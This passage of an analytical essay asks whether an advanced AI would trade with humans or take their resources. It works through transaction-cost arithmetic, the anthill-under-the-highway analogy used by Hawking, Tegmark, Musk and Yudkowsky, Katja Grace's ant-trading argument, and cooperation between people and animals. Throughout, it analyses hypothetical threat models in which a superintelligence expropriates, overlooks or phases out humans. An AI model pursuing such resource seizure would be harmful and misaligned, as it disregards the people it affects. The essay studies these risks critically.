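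The records for single products have even more gaps. Baldwin and Harrigan (2007), in *Zeros, Quality and Space*, examined US imports in 2005, which fell into nearly 17,000 product categories and came from 228 countries. Of the more than 3.8 million possible combinations of product and country, over 90% had no recorded imports. Some of these gaps have nothing to do with transaction costs. The United States imports no bananas from Canada because Canada has none to sell, and many of the 228 countries are tiny places like Pitcairn and Vatican City. But when Baldwin and Harrigan kept only 100 larger countries, 86% of the combinations were still empty. For exports, they counted only products that American firms sold to at least one country, and 82% of the combinations were empty, or 70% for the larger countries.

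A country may export none of a product to another even without a fixed cost of entering the market. In Jonathan Eaton and Samuel Kortum's model, which relies only on comparative advantage, each country buys each product from the cheapest source, so most potential suppliers sell it nothing. The model implies that an exporter is less likely to sell a given product to a large country, because large countries are often their own cheapest suppliers. A fixed cost of entry implies the opposite, at least in the standard version of Melitz's model, because exporters can recover the cost more easily in a larger market. Baldwin and Harrigan found that the United States exports more kinds of product to larger markets at a given distance, which supports the fixed-cost explanation. But they also found that the average price of American exports rises with distance, whereas Melitz's model implies that the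 cheapest goods are sold to the most distant markets. Their own model accounts for this by letting firms compete on quality, and it keeps the fixed cost.

Even so, fixed costs may be the smaller part of the explanation. Melitz's model assumes that buyers will take a little of every product at any price, so freight alone can never reduce trade to zero. Real buyers stop buying at some price. Anderson and Zhang (2020), in *Latent Exports*, allowed for this in a study of 75 countries and 25 manufacturing industries in 2006. For each pair of countries that did not trade, they estimated how far the pair was from trading and compared this with what it would have traded without frictions. Costs that rise with the quantity shipped accounted for 52% of the variation they could explain, fixed costs for 24%, and differences in buyers' incomes for 24%. The split is rough because they used distance to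 measure the costs that rise with quantity and the regulatory cost of starting a firm to measure fixed costs. In their simulation of Ethiopian leather exports, a 10% cut in fixed costs opened 21 new markets, while a 10% cut in the costs that rise with quantity opened 39.

A small partner can help cover a fixed cost by offering a larger quantity, but if each unit costs more to trade than it is worth, a larger quantity increases the loss.

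None of these studies shows that a lack of trade is dangerous. In 2006 the United States and Tajikistan traded no leather goods with each other, and no one in Tajikistan lost property because of it. Two countries that don't trade with each other usually have other partners, and the lack of a deal doesn't make either one easier to invade. The data are evidence that possible gains from trade often go unrealised, but they don't show how a dominant agent treats a party it has no reason to deal with. That depends on R − C, the value of the party's resources minus the cost of taking them.

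The cost of dealing with a weaker party can still remove the protection that trade would have given it. If the dominant agent's net gain is 5 from taking (R − C) and 8 from trade (T), it trades. If the cost of dealing then rises by 4, T falls to 4 and the agent does better by taking. The weaker party can therefore lose its protection well before the cost of dealing uses up the whole gain from trade.

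### A partner a thousand times slower

When one party works much faster than the other, even a short conversation can take the faster party longer than doing the task alone. Suppose a task takes a human an hour and an AI 3.6 seconds. If the AI spends 10 seconds explaining the task and checking the result, it loses 6.4 seconds by handing the task over, so it would not trade even if the human worked for free.

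If explaining and checking take only 1 second, the AI saves 2.6 seconds. It will pay no more for the human's hour than what it could produce in those 2.6 seconds, which might still be a good deal of money. But if the AI is a thousand times faster at everything, the human could produce the same amount in about 43 minutes, so he would do better to spend the hour working for himself. For both to gain, the AI has to pay in something it produces at least 1,385 times faster than the human (3,600 ÷ 2.6). If explaining and checking took no time, any lead above a thousand would be enough. The one second therefore rules out trades in which the two parties' opportunity costs differ by less than about 38%.

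Suppose the AI must first spend 600 seconds finding the human, learning what he can do and agreeing terms. At a saving of 2.6 seconds a task, it recovers that time only with the 231st task, even if the human works for free. If his pay uses up half of the saving, it needs 462 tasks.

| Set-up cost | Cost of dealing per task | Saving per task, before pay | First task at which the AI comes out ahead |
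|---|---|---|---|
| none | 10 seconds | −6.4 seconds | never |
| none | 1 second | 2.6 seconds | 1st |
| 600 seconds | 1 second | 2.6 seconds | 231st |
| 6,000 seconds | 0.1 seconds | 3.5 seconds | 1,715th |

The human needs nearly six 40-hour weeks to do 231 of these tasks. The AI could do all of them in 14 minutes.

Whether a still faster AI would find humans less worthwhile to deal with depends on what takes up the time it spends dealing with them. If that time is all the AI's own thinking, a tenfold increase in speed shortens it and the task in the same proportion. The AI can then do the task itself in 0.36 seconds or deal with the human in 0.1, so trade is as worthwhile as before. But some of the time may depend on the human's speed. A person talking at an ordinary pace gets through about 25 words in 10 seconds, and an AI that has to follow the conversation live cannot speed this up.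 Suppose the human's speed determines half of the one second spent dealing with them. After the tenfold increase, dealing with the human takes 0.55 seconds and doing the task takes 0.36, so the AI stops trading, even though the human is as good at the job and as easy to talk to as before.

### Contracts, waiting and copies

This arithmetic may be too pessimistic, for several reasons. Let *s* be the number of seconds the AI needs to do each task itself, *d* the number it spends dealing with the human on each task, *p* the human's pay per task, and *F* the set-up cost, with *p* and *F* also measured in seconds of the AI's work. Over *n* tasks the AI gains *n*(*s* − *d* − *p*) − *F*. Each reason affects a different part of this expression.

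Standing arrangements spread the set-up cost over a larger *n*. Coase noted in 1937 that one long contract avoids some of the cost of making several short ones. Other people may also bear part of *F*. The organisers of medieval English fairs provided premises, security and a court for settling disputes, so two merchants who met there did not have to arrange these themselves. An agent acting for many small traders could have a similar effect.

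A standing arrangement can also lower *d*, since the parties need not bargain over each task. As Dahlman observed, people partly choose their set-up costs, just as a firm chooses how much to spend on its plant. An AI might spend 6,000 seconds instead of 600 on training a worker and building an automatic check, to cut *d* from 1 second to 0.1. The extra time is worth spending if the AI expects to hand over more than 6,000 tasks, about three years of full-time work.

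If *d* is greater than *s*, no number of tasks can make up for the fixed cost, because each one adds to the loss. The arrangement also has to last. If the AI's time for the task halved every year while *d* stayed at 1 second, by the third year the AI would need only 0.9 seconds to do the task itself, and it would let the contract lapse. A long contract also has a drawback for the worker, since the employer usually settles the details later. Coase remarked that an employment contract with no limits on the employer's powers would amount to voluntary slavery. The arrangement that takes the dominant agent the least effort to run may give the weaker party very little say.

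The calculation above assumes that the AI does other work during the human's hour, since it has no reason to sit idle. Sitting idle would lose it 3,600 seconds, enough time to do the task a thousand times. Getting the result late can still lose the AI time, which must be subtracted from the saving on each task. If other work depends on the result, this loss can easily exceed the saving. With *d* at 1 second, the AI loses its whole saving if the delay holds up just 0.07% of its work for that hour. This rules out humans for a step in the middle of a fast project. Delay matters much less for work that nobody needs soon, such as keeping watch over a forest for a year.

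The most important objection is that an AI that can run many copies of itself may have plenty of attention to spare. A ten-second interruption is a nuisance to a person, who has only one stream of attention, but an AI could start another copy to talk to the human while the rest carry on. This lowers the value of every second in the calculation, including the seconds saved. A copy that can spend 10 seconds managing the human could instead do the task itself in 3.6 seconds. For the same reason, it doesn't help the human if computing power is scarce and has better uses, as Noah Smith argues. Scarcity raises the value of both the seconds saved and the seconds spent dealing with the human, so the AI still loses if dealing takes more time than it saves (*d* > *s*).

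Copies do help in two other ways. First, a smaller model could deal with the human. If it cost a twentieth as much to run, its 10 seconds would count as half a second of the main model's time, and the AI would save 3.1 seconds a task. This works as long as the smaller model can't do the task itself. Second, copies can share what they learn. Much of the set-up cost would go on learning how people communicate, what they are good at and how often they make mistakes, and an AI has to learn that only once. Spread over a billion possible workers, this part of *F* is negligible, which leaves only the cost of getting to know each person.

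The set-up cost therefore seems a weak reason to expect an advanced AI to ignore humans. The cost per task is a stronger one, although better translation and automatic checking might lower it a great deal. Whether the AI deals with humans then depends largely on its alternatives. Coase argued that a firm stops growing when organising one more transaction internally costs as much as buying from outside, and that internal costs rise partly because managers get worse at their job as they take on more. An AI that needs more work done can hire a human or start another copy of itself, which already understands the instructions. If it can manage its copies without the difficulties that limit human firms, it may keep adding them long after a human manager would have looked for a supplier.

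## The anthill under the highway: harm done without noticing

An AI that compares hiring a human with starting another copy of itself has already considered the human as a possible supplier. Writers on AI risk often describe a dominant agent that never considers the weaker party in this way. They compare it to people who destroy an anthill while building a road or a dam, though they wish the ants no harm. Several writers have used this image since the early 2010s to argue for different things, and readers can easily mistake it for a claim about trade, which most of those writers were not making.

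### From alien highways to AI

Michio Kaku, a physicist and science writer, used the anthill to explain why humans might fail to recognise aliens. Wait But Why's *The Fermi Paradox* (2014), an essay on why nobody has found signs of other civilisations, quotes his version. People are building a ten-lane superhighway next to an anthill in a forest, without harming the ants, and Kaku asks whether the ants could understand what a highway is or what its builders intend.

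The essay then turns to what the builders notice. It suggests that when Pizarro marched into Peru, he neither stopped to talk to anthills nor went out of his way to smash them, because they were irrelevant to him. The people of Peru were highly relevant to him, and he conquered them, so being noticed doesn't guarantee safety either.

Kaku has also applied the highway analogy to AI. In *How Likely Is a "Terminator" Future?* (2016), he imagines the internet becoming self-aware and deciding that humans are in the way. This time the builders pave over the anthill, though they don't dislike the ants. He thought this might become a serious question by the end of the century, but that it was much too early to panic.

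The physicist Stephen Hawking gave the best-known version of the anthill comparison in a Reddit Q&A in October 2015. *Hawking Reddit AMA on AI* (Tegmark, 2015) reproduces the exchange. A teacher asked how to explain Hawking's views to students who had heard in the media that he feared "evil AI". Hawking replied that the real risk "isn't malice but competence". A machine could harm people without hating them, just as someone in charge of a hydroelectric project may have nothing against ants and still flood an anthill.

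Max Tegmark, a physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, a group concerned with AI risks, told almost the same story that month in Scientific American's *Max Tegmark on the Threat of a Robot Takeover*. In his version, the person in charge discovers the anthill just before turning the water on, and floods it anyway. Tegmark explains that this person had different goals from the ants and was more powerful.

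In a 2016 TED talk, the neuroscientist and philosopher Sam Harris said that people sometimes take care not to step on ants, but that when ants get in the way of something like a new building, "we annihilate them without a qualm". He feared that people would build machines that treated humans with similar disregard. *Sam Harris TED Talk* (Davey, 2016) describes him as trying to alarm an audience that he thought had too little emotional response to this danger.

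Elon Musk made the anthill comparison in *Do You Trust This Computer?*, a documentary he promoted on Twitter in April 2018 (Ducharme, *Elon Musk Is Railing Against AI Again*, 2018). SmartCompany, an Australian business site, quotes him as saying that an AI with a goal would destroy humanity "without even thinking about it" if humanity were in the way. He added that road builders destroy anthills even though they do not hate ants. He later said he meant this as a risk, not a prediction.

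In a 2025 interview with the journalist Ezra Klein, Yudkowsky replaced the road with a skyscraper built where ants used to live. He said the builders only want a skyscraper and don't wish to kill anything. Newport, in *Why Are We Talking About Superintelligence?*, takes him to mean that humans will be so puny that superintelligences "won't consider us at all". But the sentence Newport quotes is about what the builders want, and they may know that the ants are there.

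Apart from Kaku's original question about aliens, all of these versions support the claim that an agent can do great harm without malice. That claim is surely right, even without the ant analogy, but it does little to show whether the agent would trade.

### What the builder knows

Undark's *When Artificial Intelligence Gets Too Clever by Half* retells Hawking's story with engineers who "don't care or even notice". Hawking had not said whether his engineer noticed the ants. The retelling makes the engineers sound more callous, but not caring and not noticing have quite different consequences for trade. The image can suggest any of these claims:

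- The builder does not notice the ants.
- The builder notices the ants but does not care what happens to them.
- The builder would deal with the ants if it paid, but sees nothing to gain.

A builder who doesn't care about whoever lives on a site may still trade with them, just as Freedonia could swap buns for hot dogs with Sylvania without caring about it. Indifference is dangerous when the site is worth more to the builder than the trade, because conscience won't stop the builder from taking it.

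If the builder sees nothing to gain from a deal, the occupants can at least try to change that. They can offer a lower price or a different product, or make the site harder to take. They may well fail, but the builder has already compared the options and could do so again with new figures.

If the builder doesn't notice the occupants, their value to the builder doesn't enter the decision, and the road follows the same route whether they are worth 8 or 800. Offering a lower price, pleading or making threats can't help them, because the builder isn't aware of any of it. A fixed cost of dealing can also prevent a good trade, but unlike inattention, it can be overcome by a large enough order.

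The occupants may make themselves noticed by fighting back or obstructing the work, but that may be too late. Suppose a dam costs 10 to build and will produce electricity worth 15, so the site is worth 5 to a builder who hasn't started. If that builder finds occupants who would be worth 8 as partners, the dam isn't worth building. Tegmark's builder finds them only after finishing the dam, when the 10 can't be recovered. Flooding the valley now brings in 15 and sparing it brings in 8, so the builder floods it, knowing that the occupants are as valuable as before.

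A builder who floods the valley knowing who lives there is also close to expropriation. The flood is a by-product of making electricity, but the builder has decided to take the occupants' land without their consent. Hawking came closer to this case in another of his Reddit answers. He said that an extremely intelligent AI would probably try to acquire more resources, because they would help it achieve almost any goal, and that this could cause problems for the humans whose resources it took. He credited the idea to the AI researcher Steve Omohundro. A machine that tries to acquire resources humans are using has a reason to find out about those humans, so this danger doesn't depend on its failing to notice them.

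### The cost of looking

An agent that unknowingly destroys something may have been careless, or it may have been right, by its own standards, not to look. Finding out who lives on a site and whether they would make good partners takes time and resources, which the agent has to spend before it knows the answer.

Suppose building over a site is worth 5 to the agent. There is a 30% chance that the occupants would be worth 8 as partners, and otherwise they are worth nothing. The agent can build at once or look first, and building destroys any chance of a partnership.

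| | Occupants worth 8 (30% chance) | Occupants worth nothing (70% chance) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build without looking | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Look first, at no cost | 8 | 5 | 5.9 |
| Look first, at a cost of 4 | 4 | 1 | 1.9 |

Looking raises the average by 0.9, from 5 to 5.9, because the agent has a 30% chance of finding a good partner, and keeping one is worth 3 more than taking the site. The agent would look if doing so used up less than 0.9, so when looking uses up 4, it builds at once.

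Over a hundred such sites, this agent destroys about 30 partners who would have brought in 240 and gains land worth 150, so it misses out on 90. But finding those partners would have cost it 400, so it has no reason to regret its policy, even if it later learns what it destroyed. Looking would not have helped the occupants of the other 70 sites either, because the agent would have built over them knowingly.

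The decision depends on what the agent expects before it looks, not on the occupants' real worth. If *q* is the chance that they would be good partners, *T* is what good partners would bring in and *V* is the value of the site, the gain from looking is *q*(*T* − *V*). This formula holds only while *qT* is less than *V*. If *qT* is greater, the agent does better to leave the site alone even without looking, on the chance that the occupants are valuable. If *q* is 30%, *T* would have to be above 16.7 for *qT* to exceed *V*.

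If a site is worth 5, good partners are worth 8 and looking costs 4, the agent never looks, however likely it is to find a partner. The gain from looking rises to 1.875 when *q* is 62.5%, then falls, because above that point the agent would spare the site anyway and looking only tells it when it could safely build. This agent will look only if somebody reduces the cost. Valuable occupants would gladly pay most of it themselves, but the agent won't notice their offer unless it looks.

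In practice, looking is seldom all or nothing. A quick survey might cost 0.2 and find half of the good partners. It would bring in 0.45 on average, so the agent would do it and skip the full investigation. Occupants who were harder to recognise would not survive, even if they were as valuable as the ones who did.

### Ants that builders have to move

Some builders in Germany have to think about ants, although the image relies on the intuition that builders do not. In February 2020, less than two years after Musk appeared in the documentary, Tesla, the car company he runs, began clearing 92 hectares of forest at Grünheide, near Berlin, for a factory. According to The Local's *Bats, birds and ants evicted for new Tesla plant near Berlin* (2020), Tesla would have to relocate forest ants, reptiles and five bats. Workers were to dig out the ant colonies with shovels and small diggers. Clean Energy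 Wire, a news service, also reported that the company planned to resettle the ants, citing a list of environmental measures that Tesla had published. Both reports describe a plan and do not show how the ants fared afterwards.

A case in Berlin shows the builder's motive more clearly. Berlinboxx's *Ameisennest blockiert Neubausiedlung* ("Ants' nest blocks new housing estate", 2025) describes a planned district of 2,500 homes on a former American military training ground. The developer had already had to wait for 993 sand lizards to be removed. Then a single nest of wood ants, a species specially protected under German law, was found under brambles and hop vines and held up the work again. The developer asked to move the nest, but the borough refused because the ants could not establish themselves elsewhere before winter. Workers would have to wait until March or April 2026 and then collect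 the ants by hand. Meanwhile, the conservation office allowed some work to continue around the nest.

The developer complained that the refusal might delay building rental flats. He waited because he needed a permit. He wasn't hoping to get anything from the ants, and there is no sign that he would have waited out of kindness. At Grünheide, too, people put pressure on the builder. Environmentalists had raised concerns, protesters had gathered at the site, and two environmental groups had gone to court to stop the felling but lost, as DW's *Tesla can cut down German forest for 'gigafactory'* (2020) reported. Tesla may also have wanted to look responsible. Brandenburg's environment minister praised the company for approaching conservationists early.

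A law like this can make looking worthwhile even when the occupants have nothing to offer. Suppose again that a site is worth 5 and that looking costs 4. There is a 30% chance of a protected nest, moving a nest costs 1, and the penalty for destroying one is 20. Building without looking now brings in 5 − 0.3 × 20 = −1 on average. Looking first brings in 5 − 4 − 0.3 × 1 = 0.7, so the builder looks and moves any nest it finds. This works only if the authorities enforce the law. If they catch one offender in four, building without looking brings in 3.5 on average, and the builder stops looking.

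Harris was therefore too sweeping when he said that people annihilate ants without a qualm, since some people search for nests and delay expensive projects to protect them. But these cases give little support to the hope that trade protects the weak, because the ants are protected by humans who care about them and can take a developer to court or refuse him a permit. To be protected from a superintelligence in the same way, humans would need someone who cared about them and had power over the superintelligence. Even this protection is limited, since the Grünheide ants were to be spared but would still lose their forest.

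### Whether a superintelligence could overlook humans

A road builder can easily miss an anthill, but it is much harder to see how a superintelligence could be unaware of humans. They would have built it, and it would probably have learned from their writing and run on electricity they supplied. In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, Conitzer points out that the analogy is weak here because humans and ants both evolved, whereas humans create AI.

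Conitzer uses the analogy differently. He supposes that ants could somehow make humans serve their interests and asks what success would look like to the ants. He also considers whether the gap between humans and a superintelligence might be much smaller than the gap between ants and humans. Perhaps the superintelligence would understand every subject about as well as a very talented person could after a lifetime of study. Humans could then follow what it was doing, with effort and some help. Conitzer doubts the gap would be this small, because humans appeared so recently that they are unlikely to be near the limit of intelligence.

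The size of the gap matters to trade because it affects whether the weaker party can understand the project, which was Kaku's original question about the ants and the highway. People who understand that a project will destroy what they live on can object or make an offer before it starts. Otherwise, they may learn about it only when the damage begins, and by then the builder has spent its 10 and has much less reason to stop.

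Not noticing can include overlooking the harm itself, as well as not considering humans as partners. The Berlin developer presumably knew that ants existed without knowing about the nest under the brambles. Similarly, an AI could know all about humanity and still fail to work out what its new cooling system would do to one valley's water supply. Or one part of a large system might have information about the valley that never reaches the part that orders the pumps, just as a digger driver may never have seen the environmental survey.

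An agent may also pay close attention to a weaker party and miss what that party needs most. Conitzer illustrates this with an invented memoir by a human who lives to serve ants. The humans build bridges for the colonies and spear anteaters. When the ants begin dying of a disease, the humans don't know what to do, or even whether to respond, because nobody has directed them to do anything beyond their usual tasks. They carry on with those tasks while the colonies collapse. This is only a story, but it describes a believable kind of failure.

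These oversights seem more likely in a hurried or moderately capable system than in a superintelligence, because greater capability should reduce the effort of looking. If that effort were 0.4 instead of 4, the agent in the example would always look, because it gains 0.9 by doing so. An oversight that killed everyone would also have to be enormous. Roads destroy particular anthills, but ants as a whole survive, partly because roads cover little of the land and partly because people want forests for their own reasons. A machine that doesn't breathe might not care about keeping the air fit for people, but if it changed the whole atmosphere or built Yudkowsky's shell around the Sun, it would almost certainly know what would happen to them. It would go ahead because it didn't care about them and because the sunlight was worth more to it than their trade.

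For a superintelligence, then, not noticing humans would mostly mean never working out whether they would be worth dealing with. This could happen even if investigating them took little effort. Suppose the AI thinks there is only a 5% chance that humans would be good partners, and so expects to gain 0.15 by investigating. It won't investigate even if doing so takes only 0.2 worth of resources. If its estimate is too low, it may never find out, because it never collects the evidence that would correct it. Humans would still be in a less hopeless position than the ants under the road, because they would know how to send the AI an offer, and reading an offer would probably take it far less effort than fully investigating everything they can do.

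## Why humans do not trade with ants

*We don't trade with ants* (Grace, 2023) argues that people don't trade with ants because ants can't make offers or understand them. Katja Grace, who works at AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI, had heard people suggest that an advanced AI might trade with humans instead of killing them, and others reply that humans don't trade with ants. She takes this reply to mean that ants have nothing worth buying and that people could just take it if they did, and she thinks both claims are wrong.

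### Hiring a million ants

Grace lists nineteen things that ants could do for people. For example, they could clear build-up from pipes, clean the outsides of tall buildings, drive other insects off crops, check for smoke inside a wall, carry glue to a crack, or stay out of people's kitchens.

She then estimates the ants' wages. An ant eats about 2 milligrams a day, so a million ants eat 2 kilograms, and that much sugar costs around $3. She raises the figure to $5 because the ants might want more than the food they need to give up foraging. She bases their output on meat ants, a colony of which takes weeks to strip a carcass. If a colony takes three weeks to strip a 1.5-kilogram bandicoot (a small Australian marsupial), it moves about 70 grams a day. The crumbs on the floor of a small cafeteria probably weigh less than a bread roll, or about 50 grams. A colony could therefore clean the floor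 for about $5 a day, while a human cleaner costs around $35 an hour.

Grace makes clear that these are guesses, and they are not quite consistent, since a colony that eats 2 kilograms a day must collect at least that much. If the meat ants lived on the 70 grams they collect, there would be only about 35,000 of them, and feeding them would cost about 10 cents a day. This correction helps her argument because it makes the ants even cheaper to feed.

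The cafeteria is an odd example, though, because ants already carry off crumbs without being paid, and people poison them for doing so. A cafeteria owner might pay for ants that came after closing time, stayed off the counters and left before breakfast. Nearly all the value of the deal comes from being able to give the ants those instructions, which is Grace's point.

Force wouldn't help the owner. People can kill ants and take their dirt and small amounts of food, but they can't seize cleaning work that the ants haven't done. If sweeping the floor takes a person an hour, trading with the ants would save the owner about $30 a day, while robbing them would bring in almost nothing. Ants that live on a building site have less protection, because the builder can take the land without their help.

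Grace concludes that trade fails because ants can't be told what people want from them or get the idea that a reward will follow. She adds that, besides language, ants may lack the necessary concepts, or the memory and stable identity to keep a promise made five minutes earlier. But she thinks a very small vocabulary would be enough to start with. If people could tell ants that they would get a plate of honey in the garden for leaving the house at once, both sides would gain.

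Grace thinks the comparison with ants fails on the most important point, because AI will be able to talk to humans. She concedes that it is too favorable to humans in another respect. Ants can do many things that people can't, whereas AI systems may eventually do everything that humans do. Humans would then be less useful to AI than talking ants would be to people, and she wonders whether AI might want to trade with ants for longer than with humans. She doesn't think AI will necessarily be able to do everything humans do as soon as it becomes very powerful, so humans might keep various niche uses for a while.

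She also considers the objection that being unable to communicate is just one way of being useless, in which case the ants still show how the powerful treat the useless. She partly accepts this, but replies that even a creature with no skills can be worth talking to, because it can move out of the way when warned, which saves others the trouble of killing it.

### What else a talking ant would need

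Grace also posted the essay on LessWrong, where several commenters thought she had put too much weight on communication. A colony that could speak would still be bad at cleaning a cafeteria if it couldn't plan the job, keep its members working, judge when the floor was clean and find the bin after somebody had moved it. Another commenter replied that ants about as clever as dogs could manage most of the jobs on Grace's list, since people could train them to do particular things on particular signals.

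Dogs understand some offers but not others. Owners and dogs make simple deals every day, such as a biscuit for sitting down. But one owner wrote that he would happily give his dog treats to stop eating deer droppings, which can lead to expensive vet visits, and that he couldn't get the offer across. Better communication would presumably make more deals possible, as Grace's argument implies.

Talking ants would also have to keep their word. A commenter called Sempervivens would refuse to deal with ants if even 1% of them took "leave or die" as an insult and devoted themselves to revenge, such as by chewing through electrical wires or scattering themselves through his bed. Suppose the cafeteria's ants save the owner $30 a day and there is a 1% chance of sabotage each day. The owner does better without them if an act of sabotage costs more than about $3,000, and a fire in the wiring could easily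 cost that. But Sempervivens is describing how ants might respond to a threat, and they would have much less reason to sabotage an owner who offered them $5 a day and left them free to refuse.

Suppose poisoning a colony costs $20 and the ants offer to stay out of the house for $1. One commenter thought people would still refuse, because ants clever enough to make that offer would be clever enough to be blamed for coming in, and the offer would look like extortion. Paying them in sugar would also feed more ants, and the colony next door could make the same offer tomorrow. The householder would gain very little unless the promise covered every ant that might turn up later.

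### Owning and breeding animals instead

In a more damaging reply, a LessWrong commenter pointed out that people can already communicate with many animals and make productive use of them, but still don't trade with them, even though some of these animals understand payment. Lassie gets the same biscuit and scratch behind the ears no matter how many millions the trainer earns. If wolves won't do what people want, people breed their descendants into animals that will. The commenter added that keeping a chimpanzee costs more than any service it could sell is worth, partly because it might attack somebody at any moment.

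Breeding changes the comparison between trading and taking. A breeder who keeps only the docile animals in each generation makes taking permanently easier, because their descendants resist less. The breeder can also reduce how much the animals eat and want. A party that can redesign its partner doesn't have to accept the partner's terms. In the economists' two-country example, Freedonia can't breed Sylvanians to accept less in trade.

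The same commenter cited the Syrian wild ass, which people drove to extinction after they found that horses were better to ride. The example is weaker than it sounds, because the wild ass survived until the 1920s, thousands of years after horses reached the Middle East. Losing its usefulness was therefore not enough to wipe it out, but it did mean that no owner would lose money when hunters shot one.

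Others objected that this account leaves out affection. People pay for animal psychiatrists and for research into making dogs live longer, and they grieve when a pet dies. The commenter didn't dispute that some animals live well, but denied that trade played any part in it. That seems right, because a dog whose owner loves it is safe even if it does no work, while a callous owner's working dog is in danger once it gets too old to work.

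Commenters on Grace's essay on the EA Forum, a site for people in the effective altruism movement, also debated whether domestication counts as trade. One of them, Robin, suggested that all domestication is arguably a trade established over evolutionary time. Lorenzo Buonanno responded with a link to a similar thread on LessWrong, where people had said that nobody trades with factory-farmed animals and that slave owners did not trade with slaves. Robin replied that humans have in effect traded with the genomes of domestic animals, which have become more numerous even if the individual animals lead worse lives. Robin added that an exploitative exchange is still a trade.

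One can use the word "trade" that way, but then trade no longer offers the protection people hope for. Far more chickens exist than would if nobody ate them, but this does not help a particular chicken on its way to slaughter. People who hope that trade will keep humans safe presumably want the humans now alive to keep their lives and property, and would not be satisfied with a large population of more obedient descendants.

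Another LessWrong commenter listed four conditions for trading with ant colonies. People would have to be able to communicate with the colonies easily, and the colonies would have to keep their bargains and do useful tasks reliably. Finally, people must be unable to build something that did the same work with fewer resources, including a new breed of ant that ate less and accepted a smaller share of the gains. The commenter expected this last condition to fail between humans and a superintelligence, even if the two could communicate well. Rob Bensinger, another writer on AI risk, argued similarly on the EA Forum that anything that kept humans around only for their usefulness would eventually phase them out.

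Grace partly anticipates this in her essay, conceding that AI may come to do everything humans do. But she assumes that the ants' abilities are fixed, including when she estimates their wages, though people who could talk to ants could probably also select the ones that listened best.

### Paying mosquitoes not to bite

Matthew Barnett, who favours developing AI quickly, defended a position close to Grace's in a reply to Lermen's post against Krier. He replaced Lermen's example of ants with mosquitoes. If people could give mosquitoes a large supply of stored blood, perhaps from cattle or pigs, in return for never biting anyone again, the mosquitoes would have reliable food and people would be free of bites and of several tropical diseases. Barnett says the deal fails because mosquitoes can't communicate or make commitments, not because people are vastly more powerful. He concludes that the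 barrier to trade is usually coordination, not power.

Another commenter answered that people are becoming powerful enough to kill every mosquito, and might do so even if they could trade with them. Barnett replied that eradication would be extremely difficult and would damage the environment, while supplying the blood would be fairly easy. A rational agent chooses the cheapest way to get what it wants, even if it doesn't care about the mosquitoes' welfare. Technology may make both eradication and stored blood cheaper, and Barnett asked why the cost of eradication should fall faster.

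Barnett's question is fair, but it overlooks a difference between the two costs. People would have to supply the blood every year, but they might have to eradicate the mosquitoes only once. If the blood costs $1 billion a year and money earns 5% interest, a fund of $20 billion would pay for the blood forever, so eradication is cheaper if it costs less than that. As Barnett says, the comparison stays the same if technology halves both costs. But eradication can cost many times more than a year's blood and still be cheaper in the long run. The blood might also feed a growing number of mosquitoes, which would raise the yearly bill unless they agreed to limit their numbers.

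Barnett said he wanted only to refute the claim that a vastly more powerful party always wipes out a weaker one instead of trading with it, and he declined to extend the argument to AI without much more discussion of what such systems would be like. The mosquitoes are a good counterexample to that claim. They support his broader conclusion less well, because he also lists domesticated animals among the creatures people coordinate with, and people who keep cattle decide when each one dies.

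### Honeyguides and dolphins

A few wild animals work with people. In parts of Africa, a bird called the greater honeyguide leads people to bees' nests. The people open the nest and take the honey, and the bird eats the wax. For *Recreational honey-hunting with honeyguides in the Kingdom of Eswatini*, Nhlabatsi, Dlamini and colleagues (2025) interviewed 83 honey hunters and beekeepers and watched one hunt. They found that the practice is common in Eswatini, mostly as a pastime for young boys who herd cattle.

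The honeyguide and the honey hunter need to understand very little about each other. The bird leads, the person follows, and each takes the part of the nest it wants. Neither can hold the other to a promise. According to one traditional explanation, a bird that isn't rewarded punishes the person by leading them to a dangerous animal the next time. *To Bees or Not to Bees* tests this against data from Yao honey hunters in Mozambique. The birds do sometimes lead people to animals other than bees, but probably not as punishment. They may instead be warning people or misremembering where a nest was.

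If the honeyguide can't punish cheating, something else must keep the arrangement going. It may last partly because the hunter came for the honey and gives up little by leaving the wax. The honeyguide can also fly off at any time, and a hunter who wants its help has to wait until it comes back.

*Synchronous human–dolphin foraging increases fishing success despite prey unpredictability* describes how people in southern Brazil fish for mullet with wild bottlenose dolphins. Fishers on the shore can't see the mullet in the murky water, and the fish may be out of reach of their nets. The dolphins can find the mullet but struggle to catch single fish in a large, fast school. They herd the school towards the shore, and the fishers know where to throw their nets when a dolphin suddenly dives or slaps its head or tail. The nets disorient the mullet, which makes them easier for the dolphins to catch.

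Fishers and dolphins both do much better when they forage in synchrony. *Facilitative interspecific interactions in marine vertebrates across scales*, a review, gives figures from Cantor and colleagues: fishers are 17 times more likely to catch mullet, and dolphins are nearly three times more likely to succeed. These figures measure how often each side catches something, not how much the catch is worth to it, so they don't show that the fishers get the larger share of the benefit. According to the review, when fish are scarce or the two sides fall out of step, the relationship may benefit only one of them, or one may start stealing from the other.

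*Physiological synchrony among human fishers during collective hunting with wild dolphins* describes the fishers' rules about who may fish where. Places along the shore go to whoever arrives first, and a fisher who catches something with a dolphin's help must give up his place if others are waiting. These rules settle disputes among the fishers and don't involve the dolphins. But the fishers value "good" dolphins, the ones known for cooperating well. This gives them a reason to keep those dolphins alive, which is the kind of protection people hope trade will provide.

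This protection is limited. Goodwill may keep a fisher from harming a dolphin, but it doesn't protect the dolphin from a polluted lagoon or other people's boats. The cooperation also doesn't always last. *Safeguarding human–wildlife cooperation* lists seven dolphin populations in Brazil, Myanmar and Australia that cooperate with fishers or did so until recently. Three no longer do. When such a partnership ends, the dolphins can still feed themselves in the sea, so they can do without the deal, unlike a farm horse in 1920.

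The dolphins find fish that the fishers can't see, and the honeyguide finds nests that people would otherwise have to search for. So neither case tests the situation that worries people about AI, in which one side is better at everything. If cheap sonar could find the mullet, the fishers would need the dolphins less.

### Monkeys that barter

Adam Smith thought that only humans "truck, barter, and exchange". AdamSmithWorks' *Smithian Exchange Among Non-Human Animals* (2021) gives a counterexample from baboons. A female grooms a mother in exchange for holding her baby, and mothers demand more grooming when there are fewer babies in the group.

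Psychologists have also taught several species of monkeys and apes, including capuchins, that they can get food by handing over tokens. But *Acquisition of object-robbing and object/food-bartering behaviours* (Leca, Gunst and colleagues, 2021) points out that most of the experiments use small numbers of laboratory-bred animals that researchers have trained one by one. The animal is usually apart from its group and has little else to do. It can refuse a particular exchange, but it can't trade with anyone else, and its safety depends on the laboratory's rules rather than on how well it trades.

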